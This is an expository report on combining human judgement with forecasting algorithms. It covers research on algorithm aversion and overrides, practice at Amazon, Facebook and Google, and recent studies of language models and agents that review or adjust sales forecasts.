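Feddersen (2024) reports in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* that a 2020 literature review by Burton and colleagues identified five causes of algorithm aversion: false expectations, a lack of control, a poor fit with how people think, a lack of incentives, and different ideas of what makes a good decision. These causes suggest different remedies, so a company that only explains its model better may not fix a problem with incentives.

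Dietvorst and Bharti found in 2020 that people become less sensitive to errors as the errors get larger. If a program always misses by 10 units, while a person misses by 2 units half the time and by 30 the other half, the program has the smaller average error, 10 against 16. But someone who cares much more about the difference between 2 and 10 than about the difference between 10 and 30 may prefer the person for the chance of a nearly perfect forecast. This declining sensitivity would make people especially likely to reject models where outcomes are hard to predict, as in much sales forecasting.

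People can also rely on an algorithm too much, and this automation bias leads to the opposite mistakes from algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) points out that researchers have mostly studied the two in different kinds of task. Studies of automation bias usually concern diagnosis, where a correct answer already exists, while studies of aversion usually concern forecasts, where every method makes mistakes. A planner does both, for example when checking whether a clerk mistyped an order and when forecasting next month's sales.

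### Giving people a little control

People who reject a model because they can't influence it may accept it if they are given a little control. In three studies reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. They were more willing to use the imperfect algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

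In the first study of 2015, the participants' forecasts were wrong by 26.6 percentiles on average and the model's by 22.1. If participants had been allowed to change each of the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles, they could have raised its average error to 24.1 at most, so even the worst possible changes would have been better than using their own forecasts.

That argument depends on whether the firm would otherwise use a model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms to forecast. Such a firm may gain from letting people make small changes if that persuades them to adopt a model. If a firm already relies on its model, small changes help only when they make the forecasts more accurate, and the British manufacturers' small overrides did little good.

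### Showing people how the model works

Software designers often hope that people will trust a model appropriately if they understand it. Feddersen tested this with 230 people he recruited online, who either worked in management or sales or were students who wanted to. Each reviewed two weeks of daily sales forecasts for three Walmart food products. The forecasts came from Prophet, a model Taylor and Letham developed at Facebook. It adds together a general level of sales, weekly and yearly patterns, and the effects of holidays.

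One group used an opaque program that displayed only past sales and the forecast. A second used a transparent program that also displayed the forecast's components. For Memorial Day 2016, for example, it broke one forecast of 70 units into a level of 72, minus 28 for the time of year, minus 17 for a Monday, plus 43 for the holiday. The third group could also redraw the components, which changed the forecasts for many days at once.

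| Program | Forecasts changed | Total change ÷ model's total error | Final error ÷ model's error | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 86% | 0.38 | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Transparent | 78% | 0.25 | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Transparent, with adjustable components | 62% | 0.32 | 1.08 | 4.31 |

People changed the forecasts less when they could see the components. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups, and on average each group made the forecasts worse. The results varied least with the transparent program and most with the adjustable one. Fewer users of the adjustable program made any changes, but some made the forecasts much worse by redrawing a component.

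Users of the opaque program, who knew least about the model, were the most satisfied and rated their understanding of it highest. Those who could adjust the components rated their understanding lowest. Many users of the two transparent programs wanted more time, experience or explanation. A company that chose its software based on which version planners liked best might therefore choose the one that encourages the most changes.

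Participants in the experiment were unlikely to make good changes because they had no information that the model lacked. Yet they earned a bonus for improving a forecast and lost nothing for making it worse. The opaque version also took less time, so experienced online workers looking for good hourly pay may have chosen it more often. Planners with real news about a promotion and some training might benefit more from seeing the components, since they could check whether the forecast already accounted for the promotion.

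Feddersen also noticed that changes improved the average forecast only for products where Prophet had done worse than simple exponential smoothing. This observation is based on just ten products, but it supports Taylor and Letham's practice of sending an analyst the forecasts that fail to beat a simple benchmark.

A program can also discourage careless changes without explaining the model. In an experiment that Feddersen's review describes, Goodwin found in 2000 that people who had to request a change explicitly or give a reason for it made fewer harmful changes but kept making the helpful ones. But Goodwin and colleagues reported in 2011 that overly restrictive programs could lead people to make larger and more harmful changes.

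### Call workers and a faulty risk score

A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to test whether professionals follow a model less when it is wrong. Workers on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that uses public records to predict how likely a child is to be placed outside the home or reported again. The program shows a single score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of placement reaches 18, it labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

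The county later discovered that some of the program's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had sometimes seen incorrect scores, though most scores were still right or nearly right. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores the program should have shown and compared them with the ones workers saw. Their data covered 27,575 records from 11,802 reports before and after the program's introduction, excluding cases in which the workers had no choice.

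Workers did use the program when choosing which cases to investigate. They investigated about 45 per cent of cases both before and after its introduction, probably because the county's resources limited the total. But among cases that the correct calculation would have labelled mandatory, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

Workers also departed from the program more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66 per cent of all cases that the program labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those it labelled by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose true score was higher and about 30 per cent of the rest.

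The investigations suggest the workers had good reasons. In that middle range, social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This is better evidence than the recalculated score, which is only another prediction. But it covers only the cases workers chose to investigate, so it can't show how many at-risk children they missed.

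Workers corrected some errors better than others. Outside the highest score range, it is unclear whether they investigated fewer cases when the displayed score was too high. They still investigated more than half of the cases mistakenly labeled mandatory, though many of these may have been fairly serious anyway.

The figures do not prove that workers recognised the faulty scores. Someone who relied on the phone call and paid little attention to the score would also have investigated more of the cases that the score underestimated. The shift towards the program's recommendations suggests that workers gave the score some weight, but they may have corrected its errors without recognising them. Workers could compensate in individual cases while the fault continued. If the county had regularly examined a sample of overrides for a common cause, it might have found the false zeros sooner.

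De-Arteaga and colleagues think two conditions probably helped. Workers could still consult the original records, which contained the correct information, and they had learned to make these decisions before the program existed. A planner who sees only the model's forecast, or who has never made one without it, lacks at least one of those advantages. The workers also handled each case themselves, so they had less opportunity to become complacent.

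### When a human limit on an algorithm helps

A company does not have to choose between free overrides and none. It can let people set limits and have the program apply them. Chen, Hu and Li studied such a limit mathematically, using the simple rule

final forecast = the smaller of the algorithm's forecast and the human cap

Suppose true average demand for brake pads is 100 sets a month. If the model forecasts 130 and a manager has set a cap of 120, the cap removes a third of the error. If the cap is 90, it lowers a perfect forecast of 100 to 90. A cap of 300 does no harm but will rarely help. A cap never makes a forecast worse if it is at or above the true figure, but the manager has to set it without knowing that figure.

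The more accurate the model, the more accurate the cap has to be to improve its forecasts. Suppose monthly sales vary randomly around 100 units with a standard deviation of 20, and the model forecasts the average of past sales. With 25 months of data, the model's average squared error is 20² ÷ 25 = 16. With 100 months, it is 4. Suppose also that the manager's cap is 10 units too low one time in twenty, whatever the model forecasts. These mistakes alone contribute 10² ÷ 20 = 5 to the average squared error. Chen and colleagues prove that a cap can't improve the forecasts if this contribution is at least as large as the model's own error. The cap therefore can't help the model with 100 months of data, but it might help the model with 25 if the manager places it well the rest of the time.

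This result depends on the model continuing to improve as it receives more data. Few products have 100 months of steady demand, and Chen and colleagues describe three situations in which more data may not be enough.

**The model lacks an important fact.** Suppose two shops have usually raised and lowered their prices together. When one raised its price, it lost few customers because the other had become more expensive too. A program with only the first shop's records will underestimate how much customers care about price and recommend charging too much.

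Suppose the number of units the shop sells is 100 − 2 × its own price + the rival's price. If the two shops' past prices averaged £33 and had a correlation of 0.5, the program will recommend about £39. If the rival now charges £30, the shop earns £2,028 at the program's price but £2,100 if the manager matches the rival. But if the rival charges £20, the shop earns £1,638 at the program's price and only £1,600 by matching.

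**The model has the wrong form.** A program may assume that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises when they actually fall along a curve. More data will then make its estimate of the line more precise, but the line will still be the wrong shape. A manager can keep the price within the range that has earned the most profit in the past without knowing the shape of the curve.

A manager's cap on the forecast limits the effect of data errors, even if nobody finds them. If a clerk types 70 for an order of 7, the model's forecast rises, but the manager's estimate of how much of the product could plausibly sell stays the same.

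In all three cases, the person knows something that the model does not, or relies on something less fragile. *Expertise, credibility of system forecasts and integration methods* (2017), an experiment on demand forecasting, similarly found that people's adjustments improved accuracy when the forecaster was relatively expert, the system's forecasts had low credibility and those forecasts badly needed correcting.

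Limits based on experience can also become outdated. If a manager in Victoria had capped each part's forecast at 150 per cent of its usual sales, the cap would have limited the damage from typing errors for two years. But after the takeover doubled the market, it would have lowered every correct forecast. A company can detect this by counting how often its limits change a forecast and checking whether those changes improve accuracy.

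## Companies that moved people from changing forecasts to maintaining systems, from the 2010s

One manager can influence thousands of forecasts by setting a cap, without editing any of them. During the 2010s, Amazon, Facebook and Google each looked for other ways to use people's knowledge without having them correct every forecast by hand.

### Amazon's "Hands off the Wheel"

Amazon buys many products before customers order them. Its vendor managers used to decide how much of a product each warehouse needed and when, negotiate the price with the supplier and place the order. In 2012 senior executives began to ask whether people needed to do this work, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, an excerpt from a book by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz.

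Ralf Herbrich joined Amazon that November as director of machine learning. His team found that textbook methods could forecast products that sold in large numbers but failed on those that sold only occasionally. He thought the methods worked for perhaps 1,000 of Amazon's 20 million products. The team tested each new formula by simulating the previous year's orders and comparing the results with those of the human buyers.

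Amazon then moved the work to software in stages:

1. When the predictions were good enough, Amazon displayed them in the vendor managers' ordering tools. The managers still decided.
2. In 2015 it named the initiative Hands off the Wheel and expected managers to let the system act on its predictions.
3. In about 2016 it moved negotiations over "lightning deals", its short sales, to a website. Suppliers entered an offer, and the software decided whether to accept it and how many units to buy.
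4. By the time of Kantrowitz's book, software did or assisted with all forecasting, pricing, purchasing and inventory planning, and Amazon had partly automated marketing and other negotiations.

*Amazon began automating warehouses a while ago*, a 2018 Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, gives the date of the lightning deals and describes how overriding the system became harder. At first, a manager who heard that a brand was planning a marketing campaign could simply increase the order. Later, anyone who overrode the system had to justify it, and Kantrowitz adds that some changes needed approval from the head of the product category. Executives also set high targets for the share of employees' actions that the system should handle alone.

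Such a target measures the share of orders the system handles alone, so a helpful override lowers the figure as much as a harmful one. If a manager changes 20 of 1,000 orders and 15 of those changes each prevent a shortage, the figure is 98 per cent. Without the manager's changes, it would be 100 per cent, but the 15 shortages would occur.

Bloomberg's sources said Amazon discouraged overrides because the software had proved accurate. Elaine Kwon, a vendor manager from 2014 to 2016, agreed that it was "a better model". But neither account includes an error rate for the software or for the managers. Herbrich's simulations could have produced both, at least for the years before the managers saw the predictions, after which their orders were no longer independent of the software.

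### From buying to repairing inputs

Amazon (2020) said the purpose was to automate tasks and reassign people to building new products, not to eliminate jobs. The employees' accounts partly support this. In another excerpt in TheWrap, a former employee whom Kantrowitz quotes under the pseudonym "Tim" said one product category had gone from 12 people to three in two years. He also said almost everyone he knew in retail had become a product or program manager, jobs in which people develop new products and projects.

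The employees also described what they had lost. Kwon said managers could no longer spend their time working out what to buy for a big holiday. When Tim asked at a meeting whether staff were working themselves out of a job, people laughed, but the presenter eventually agreed that fewer people would be involved.

Automation may not explain the whole decline in vendor managers. In 2015 independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace overtook the retail team in sales, with about twice the profit margin. By 2018 Amazon was merging the two groups, and that year it also made a rare round of layoffs. Amazon would probably have needed fewer vendor managers even with less accurate forecasts.

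Kantrowitz calls the Amazon vendor managers who stayed "more auditors than doers". Herbrich said that a manager who once handled a few hundred products now handled between 10,000 and 100,000, though a company spokesperson said he had used these numbers only as an example. According to Herbrich, when something goes wrong, managers need to work out which of the program's inputs is at fault instead of changing the number of units to buy.

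Amazon's system was failing to forecast some basic fashion products, including white socks. Herbrich could not believe that white socks were hard to predict, so he ordered a review of the inputs. The review found 58,000 colour categories, many of them misspellings or unusual spellings. Once Amazon had standardised the colours, the forecasts returned to normal.

Kantrowitz does not explain how the spellings affected the forecast, but a program that treats "white", "wht" and "whit" as three colours would split one sock's sales history into three. A buyer who overrode the sock forecast would have fixed one order and left the same fault in every other product with a misspelt colour. Finding the fault also took ordinary knowledge of the trade, since someone had to realise that socks should be easy to forecast. But that person was the head of machine learning, so the case doesn't show that vendor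 managers with tens of thousands of products could find such faults themselves.

### Facebook's adjustable model

Herbrich's team could inspect its model, but most business analysts can't do much with a forecasting model's technical settings. Taylor and Letham designed Prophet so that analysts could adjust the settings for each part of its forecast (the trend, the seasonal pattern and the holiday effects).

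The trend is either a line whose slope can change on certain dates, called changepoints, or a curve that flattens as it approaches a maximum. The seasonal pattern is a sum of smooth waves that repeat every week or year. More waves let it follow sharper changes but increase the risk of fitting noise. The program estimates holiday effects separately because holiday dates often move. For example, the analyst lists past and future Thanksgivings, and the program estimates a typical effect from the past ones. It can do the same for the days before and after.

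| Setting | What the analyst may know | What the setting does |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | The size of the market | Sets the level at which growth stops |
| Changepoints | When a product changed | Lets the slope of the trend change on that date |
| Holidays and seasons | Which events matter in which country | Adds an effect for each event or cycle |
| Smoothing | How much the trend and seasons really vary | Makes the forecast steadier or more responsive |

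The capacity an analyst sets can greatly change a long-range forecast. Suppose a service has 500,000 users and is gaining 25,000 a month. If the analyst sets the capacity at 1 million, the growth curve reaches about 769,000 users after one year and 973,000 after three. With the same current growth and a capacity of 2 million, it reaches about 852,000 after one year and 1,572,000 after three. An analyst who had misjudged the market would hardly notice in the first year.

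The system estimates how wrong its forecasts are likely to be by making *simulated historical forecasts*, each based only on the data available at a past date. For forecasts H days ahead, Taylor and Letham usually make one every H/2 days. In their example, which forecast up to 180 days ahead, they used nine starting dates, one per quarter. Forecasts made a day apart have almost the same errors, so starting one every day would have required far more computing but added little information. The system then fits a smooth curve to the errors to show how they grow as forecasts extend further ahead.

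Three patterns in these errors can send a forecast to an analyst:

| Pattern | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model does much worse than simple methods | Its trend or seasonal pattern is wrong | Adjust that part of the model |
| Every method has a large error on the same date | An unusual event | Remove that date from the data |
| Errors jump between one starting date and the next | The underlying behaviour has changed | Add a changepoint, or model the two periods separately |

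Taylor and Letham give no numerical thresholds for these patterns, so each organisation has to choose its own. The method is also slow to detect a recent change, because a 180-day forecast can't be fully scored until 180 days after it starts. An analyst who knows about last month's product launch should enter the changepoint without waiting for a flag.

### How accurate Prophet turned out to be

Facebook's launch announcement, *Prophet forecasting at scale* (2017), claimed that forecasts made with Prophet's default settings were often as accurate as those of skilled forecasters and took much less effort. In Taylor and Letham's paper, Prophet had the lowest error of five automatic methods, but the comparison used only one series, the number of events people created on Facebook each day. Taylor and Letham admitted that they had only anecdotal evidence that analysts' changes improved accuracy.

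Later comparisons were mostly less favourable to Prophet. Nixtla's *AutoARIMAProphet adapter* reports a test on more than 100,000 series in which ARIMA, an older statistical method, had an average percentage error 17 per cent lower than Prophet's and needed far less computing time. Nixtla, which makes a rival forecasting library and so has an interest in the result, attributes Prophet's popularity mainly to its ease of use. Shapiro and Panvelwala (2026) were more favourable in *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework*. They compared Prophet with ARIMA and a machine-learning method on Tesla's share price and on retail data, and called Prophet's accuracy competitive, but they recommended it mainly because other people can easily reproduce its forecasts.

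*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compared 25 methods of forecasting monthly spending by 1,887 customers of Field Nation, an American marketplace where businesses hire technicians. Prophet came last, with an average scaled error of 1.23, compared with 1.10 for repeating the figure from the same month of the previous year and 0.81 for the best method, a neural network trained on all the customers together.

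That ranking may not apply elsewhere. Field Nation's own standard method came 23rd of 25 for individual customers but second of 19 for the company's total, because the total is much smoother. The data were also monthly, so they had no weekly pattern and little scope for holiday effects, both of which Prophet was built to handle. The tests used automatic forecasts, whereas Taylor and Letham expected analysts to correct the bad ones. But people in Feddersen's experiment made Prophet's forecasts slightly worse by redrawing its components, which gives little reason to assume that corrections would make Prophet as accurate as the higher-ranked methods.

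Field Nation has also automated the choice of method. Its program scores each method on a customer's past, then averages the forecasts of the best three that meet its other tests. In a test on past months, this reduced errors by 23.5 per cent compared with the standard method, though using the neural network for nearly everyone would have done almost as well. Islam and Mohammed also found that, for customers with irregular spending, the program's 95 per cent ranges contained the actual figure only about 74 per cent of the time. Someone had to compare groups of customers to find this fault, because neither the point forecasts nor one customer's surprising month could reveal it.

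### Google's division by cost

Facebook's system chooses forecasts for review based on their errors, while Olavson considers what an error would cost. He distinguishes *tactical* forecasts, which are frequent and short-range, from *strategic* ones, which are rare, long-range and expensive to get wrong. His test is the return on human time, which differs greatly between the two.

Suppose ten people each spend 20 hours reviewing a data-centre plan, at £100 an hour. The review costs £20,000. If it lowers the chance of a £10 million shortage by 5 percentage points, it saves £500,000 on average. At the same rate, ten minutes of a planner's time on the weekly forecast for a cheap car part costs about £17 and may save only a few pounds before next week's forecast replaces it. Doing that for 60,000 parts would cost £1 million a week.

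Olavson contrasts this with advice from fifty years earlier, when the question was how much computing time a more accurate forecast was worth. Computing is now cheap enough that people's time usually costs more.

Google's fully automatic forecasts for server components would have required three times the safety stock because past demand included sudden jumps from product launches and changes to the machines that customers requested. The forecasts had to allow for another jump at any time, even though customers often knew when one was coming.

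A company can hold less stock if it knows when its customers' launches will happen. In a simplified example, demand is normally about 100 units a quarter, with a standard deviation of 10, but a launch raises it to about 200 in one quarter out of ten. To have enough stock 95 per cent of the time, a company that doesn't know when launches will happen has to hold 200 units every quarter. If customers announce their launches, it can hold 116 in ordinary quarters and 216 in launch quarters, an average of 126.

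Google therefore treated customers' forecasts as proposals and checked them against statistical forecasts. Olavson's team stopped forecasting individual components and instead forecast demand for computing and storage, which was steadier and easier to compare with customers' plans. When the two forecasts differed greatly, everyone sometimes accepted that the customer knew about a coming change. In other cases, the data scientists removed an unusual event from the history or adjusted the model, or the two forecasts converged over several cycles.

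| | Customers' forecasts alone | Automatic forecasts (never used) | Forecasts checked against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety stock, relative to the original | 1 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Excess stock from biased forecasts | About 30% of forecast | None expected | None |
| On-time delivery | Poor | Good, in theory | Good |

These results come from the leader of the team that designed the process, and the middle column is hypothetical. When Google added human review, it also changed the quantity it forecast, built software to collect customers' forecasts and began tracing each large shortage or excess to its cause. The table therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from people's judgement.

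### Approval settings in commercial software

Companies that buy their forecasting software choose in its settings how much people review the forecasts. Oracle's *Appendix* on forecast approval, from its retail software documentation, describes three options. With manual approval, a person has to approve each forecast and can change it first. With automatic approval, the program accepts each forecast unchanged. With approval by exception, the company chooses a set of alerts, and people review the forecasts that trigger them. The program classifies unapproved forecasts as urgent, required, optional or informational.

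Oracle describes four alerts, each with limits that the company can adjust:

- The forecast differs greatly from recent sales. The program compares only the next few periods, because a 52-week average would mix the busy season with the quiet one.
- The forecast differs greatly from the last one approved.
- The forecast differs greatly from last year's sales, and the item sells fast enough to matter. With limits of 50 per cent and 10 units a week, a change from 15 to 30 units would raise an alert, but a change from 1 to 3 would not.
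- A peak in the forecast, perhaps from several overlapping promotions, is much higher than any past sales.

All four work before the sales happen, unlike a tracking signal, which needs measured forecast errors. But each can miss a fault that affects both figures it compares, such as corrupted sales data that has also distorted the forecast.

Automatic approval can also weaken the comparison with the last approved forecast. Suppose the limit is 10 per cent and a faulty forecast rises by 5 per cent a week. The program approves it every week, and each approved forecast becomes the standard for the next. After ten weeks the forecast is 63 per cent too high and has never triggered that alert. The comparison with last year's sales would probably catch it, so a company should not rely on one alert.

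### Planners' jobs in 2025 and 2026

Many companies now want "touchless" forecasting, which Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, describes as removing the need for frequent manual inputs and regular human intervention. Gartner predicted that 70 per cent of large organisations would adopt AI-based forecasting by 2030. But according to IT-Online's *Supply chain autonomous planning will see gradual growth* (2026), Gartner also predicts that by 2030 only 5 per cent of organisations automating their planning will make at least a tenth of their planning decisions autonomously. A program might therefore forecast brake pad sales without help while a person still decides how many to order.

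Gartner wants planners to change from "data administrators" into "plan orchestrators" who work with other departments. It also advises companies to check whether planners are going back to their old tools, which suggests that planners may still make forecasts themselves after the software is installed. Gartner's *Preparing Supply Chain Planners for the AI-Enabled Future* warns that planners may see "autonomous planning" as a threat to their role and engage with it less.

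Gibson (2026), in *AI drives supply chain headcount down*, reports Gartner's finding that nearly half of supply chains had cut staff over two years, by 10.5 per cent on average, mainly because of AI. Two-thirds of supply chain leaders said the cuts were concentrated among entry-level staff. The figures cover all supply chain jobs, so they don't show how many forecasting jobs were cut. But if companies stop hiring beginners, they may later lack people with enough experience to supervise the software, as Bainbridge feared in 1983.

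Having fewer routine tasks may not lighten the workload either. At an event held by GAINS, a planning software company, a speaker described planners who open their SAP system to 500 exceptions every morning and cannot get through them, since even at one minute each they would take more than eight hours. The speaker also said that experienced planners were becoming scarce. GAINS sells a remedy for this problem, so the number may not be typical, but a planner with that many exceptions has no time to look for a cause they share, such as a misspelt colour.

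### Who may override

All three companies' designs let people add what they know before the system produces the final forecast. They clean product names, enter a market's size or report an upcoming launch. Such inputs can improve many later forecasts, or damage just as many if they are wrong.

The companies gave different people the power to change a result:

| Company | Who may change it | Check on the change |
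|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A vendor manager, with a justification and sometimes a senior manager's approval | Targets for the share of work done without people |
| Facebook | An analyst, by changing the model | Simulated forecasts at past dates |
| Google, for strategic forecasts | Customers, finance and operations staff together | Comparison with statistical forecasts, and later a review of large errors |

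Amazon's rule discourages careless changes, but it also discourages a vendor manager from acting on real news about a marketing campaign. If the manager could enter the campaign as an input, the system could use the news without an override. Facebook's analysts can act alone and see at once how a new setting would have performed in the past, though that is little help with an event that has no precedent. At Google, the people who would suffer from a shortage have to agree with those who would pay for the excess stock. They may need several forecasting cycles to settle a disagreement, which is acceptable for a data centre planned years ahead but too slow for a retail delivery due next week.

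## Language models as reviewers, adjusters and forecasters, 2023 to 2026

A planner who faces 500 exceptions every morning could pass some of them to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can follow written instructions and, in many recent versions, read charts. Researchers have tried using such models to find bad forecasts, to adjust forecasts for coming events, and to forecast elections, prices and wars.

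### A reviewer that reads charts

Oracle's alerts compare one number with another. A planner looking at a chart can also notice faults that nobody has written a rule for, such as a seasonal pattern that stops where the forecast begins. In *The Forecast Critic*, Bhan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), most of them at Amazon, tested whether language models can do this too. They showed each model a chart of past values and the forecast, and asked whether the forecast was reasonable. The model had to give a reason in one or two sentences before choosing an answer. Like Oracle's alerts, this check happens before any sales data arrive, so it could prevent a bad order.

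The first test used 500 charts of artificial data. Half showed a correct forecast, and half showed one that the researchers had spoiled by moving it up or down, changing its trend, adding false spikes, or stretching or compressing its cycle. The researchers made more spoiled forecasts than they needed and kept the worst three-quarters, so most of the faults were easy to see. One human expert labelled the same charts. When the test mixed all four kinds of fault, the expert had an F1 score of 0.97, and the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had 0.88.

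F1 combines *precision*, the share of flagged forecasts that are faulty, with *recall*, the share of faulty forecasts that the reviewer flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Bhan and colleagues calculated it once for the faulty forecasts and once for the sound ones, then took the average. A reviewer that judges 88 per cent of both groups correctly scores 0.88. But so does one that flags only 78 per cent of the faulty forecasts and 2 per cent of the sound ones. The difference matters little when half the forecasts are faulty. It matters a great deal in the earlier example of 60,000 forecasts with 600 faults:

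| Reviewer | Faults flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 88% of faulty and 12% of sound forecasts (F1 0.88) | 528 | 7,128 | 7% |
| Flags 78% of faulty and 2% of sound forecasts (F1 0.88) | 468 | 1,188 | 28% |
| Flags 97% of faulty and 3% of sound forecasts (F1 0.97) | 582 | 1,782 | 25% |

A company can't tell from the F1 score whether the model would give its planners a useful list or thousands of false alarms. Even a reviewer as good as the human expert might produce a list that is three-quarters false alarms.

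The other models were Claude 4.0 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning, Claude 4.0 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick. All date from the first half of 2025. Much newer models exist, but they may not be better at this task, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat its successors in the mixed test. The models were good at spotting a wrong trend, with F1 above 0.9, but struggled with stretched or compressed cycles, which gave the expert little difficulty.

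The researchers then gave the models the dates of past and coming promotions. The charts varied in whether past promotions had raised sales and whether the forecast showed a spike for the next one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet again did best, with an F1 of 0.84. Every model did worst when past promotions had raised sales but the forecast showed no spike for the next one, an omission that would cause a shop relying on the forecast to run out of stock. Bhan and colleagues found this weakness especially worrying because catching a forgotten promotion is one of the main reasons to have a reviewer.

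For a test on real data, they took 1,000 daily product series from the M5 competition, a public contest in forecasting retail sales. Chronos, a general-purpose forecasting model, supplied 28-day forecasts. At first the language models called the vast majority of them unreasonable, so the researchers told them to flag only obvious errors. The models interpreted "obvious" very differently:

| Reviewer | Forecasts flagged | Median error of unflagged forecasts | Median error of flagged forecasts |
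|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9% | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Claude 4.0 Opus | 39% | 0.25 | 0.29 |

(The error measure, a scaled form of the continuous ranked probability score, covers the whole range that Chronos forecast, and lower is better.)

The flagged forecasts were less accurate than the others for every model, so the flags were informative. But the threshold for flagging, the word "obvious", has no numerical definition, and a company that switched models could find its exception report twenty times as long. Every model also failed to flag some forecasts with very large errors. Some of the flagged products may have had erratic sales, in which case no planner could have corrected the forecasts.

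This system replaces a person's first look at each forecast. In Victoria, nobody had time to look at the forecasts for 60,000 parts, so a model that did would have added a check, not replaced one. The executive would still have had to find out why a forecast was wrong.

### An agent that adjusts the baseline

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese travel company Trip.com, describes a system that makes the change itself. The "last mile" is the work of turning a baseline forecast into one that a business can use, which planners have usually done. The system gives this work to an *agent*, a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next.

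The baseline comes from TimesFM, a forecasting model that its users can apply to new data without training it again. The agent then works in four steps:

1. It looks up holidays in the forecast period, sales around the same holidays in earlier years, and notes on how its own past changes turned out.
2. For each event it writes a proposal with the dates, the direction and size of the effect, the evidence and a level of confidence.
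3. It changes the forecast through a few permitted actions. It can multiply, add to or cap the values over a range of dates, or replace the values on particular days.
4. A program checks each action. The agent can't alter past sales, the baseline or any date outside the forecast period, and the program records every change it accepts.

These limits solve a problem that hampered the studies of British companies. The system always keeps the baseline next to the final forecast, so anyone can calculate the forecast value added. It also records a reason for every change, which none of the four companies did well.

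Liao and colleagues tested the agent on daily ticket sales for one popular domestic air route, from January 2024 to early May 2026. They rescaled the numbers to keep the real volumes secret. One test covered 23 days around the Spring Festival of 2026, when sales on this route fall steeply. TimesFM kept forecasting between 842 and 1,449 tickets a day through the holiday. The agent found that sales on the corresponding days of the 2025 festival were mostly between 347 and 523, and used those figures instead. Its average percentage error during the holiday was 33 per cent, compared with 263 per cent for TimesFM and 156 per cent for Prophet, which was given the holiday dates.

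A longer test covered 126 days and four holidays. The table gives the average error in rescaled tickets per day. The row for ordinary days is calculated from the published averages.

| Period | Prophet | TimesFM alone | TimesFM with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year (3 days) | 241 | 304 | 28 |
| Spring Festival (9 days) | 509 | 743 | 89 |
| Qingming Festival (3 days) | 199 | 324 | 169 |
| Labour Day (5 days) | 188 | 516 | 59 |
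| The other 106 days | 153 | 204 | 205 |
| All 126 days | 183 | 260 | 186 |

The agent's advantage came entirely from 20 days. On ordinary days its forecasts were about as accurate as the baseline, because it left the regular pattern to the model, as Fildes and colleagues wanted planners to do. But Prophet was more accurate on ordinary days, so the agent's average error in tickets over the full period was no smaller than Prophet's.

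The results show that the agent can find a relevant holiday and apply last year's figures to it, but not that this requires a language model. A simple rule that copied sales from the same holiday a year earlier might have done nearly as well. The study didn't compare the agent with such a rule or with a human planner. At Qingming, the agent corrected only the last of the three days, and the error there stayed large.

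The researchers also tried letting the agent learn from its mistakes. After each forecast period, it compares the baseline and its own version with actual sales and stores a short lesson. A trial on three ordinary weeks gave only two comparisons, too few to show whether the memory helps. Lessons from the first week raised the second week's forecast error from 12.4 to 13.2 per cent, and lessons from the first two weeks lowered the third week's error from 8.0 to 5.2 per cent.

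No person approves the agent's changes, though Liao and colleagues plan to add "user approval loops for high-impact revisions". An approver could check the agent's log for mistakes. For instance, the agent lowered the forecast for 9 to 14 February, the days before the festival, but the evidence it recorded describes 15 to 23 February, the festival itself, as the working days before the holiday. The change still used suitable figures from 2025, but an approver who noticed the error would know to check the dates.

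### Helping people forecast world events

Sales planners usually have a baseline to start from, but people forecasting whether a government will fall often don't, which is why political forecasting remained mostly human work for so long.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tried to combine people and models before today's language models existed. In its Hybrid Forecasting Competition, research teams built systems in which volunteers could draw on machine forecasts. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of one such system, SAGE, in which 1,085 people forecast 398 questions over eight months. SAGE was more accurate than a comparison group without machine forecasts. Skilled forecasters who saw the machine forecasts also did better than those who saw only historical data. So both people and models had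 something to contribute at that time.

Forecasters could soon get a different kind of help by discussing a question with a language model. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, asked 991 people to forecast six questions. Some had a GPT-4 assistant instructed to follow the methods of the best forecasters. Others had one instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates, and a control group had an older model that gave no forecasts. Both GPT-4 assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter, which suggests that much of the benefit did not depend on good forecasting advice. However, the study used only six questions, and one of them strongly affected the results.

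The trial compared people who had a good assistant with people who had a poor one. Once models forecast well, an organisation also needs to know whether a person improves the model's forecasts.

### AI systems against expert forecasters

*Superforecasters* are people with outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares them with AI systems on the institute's own benchmark. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and a program generates the rest from databases of share prices, economic figures and armed conflicts.

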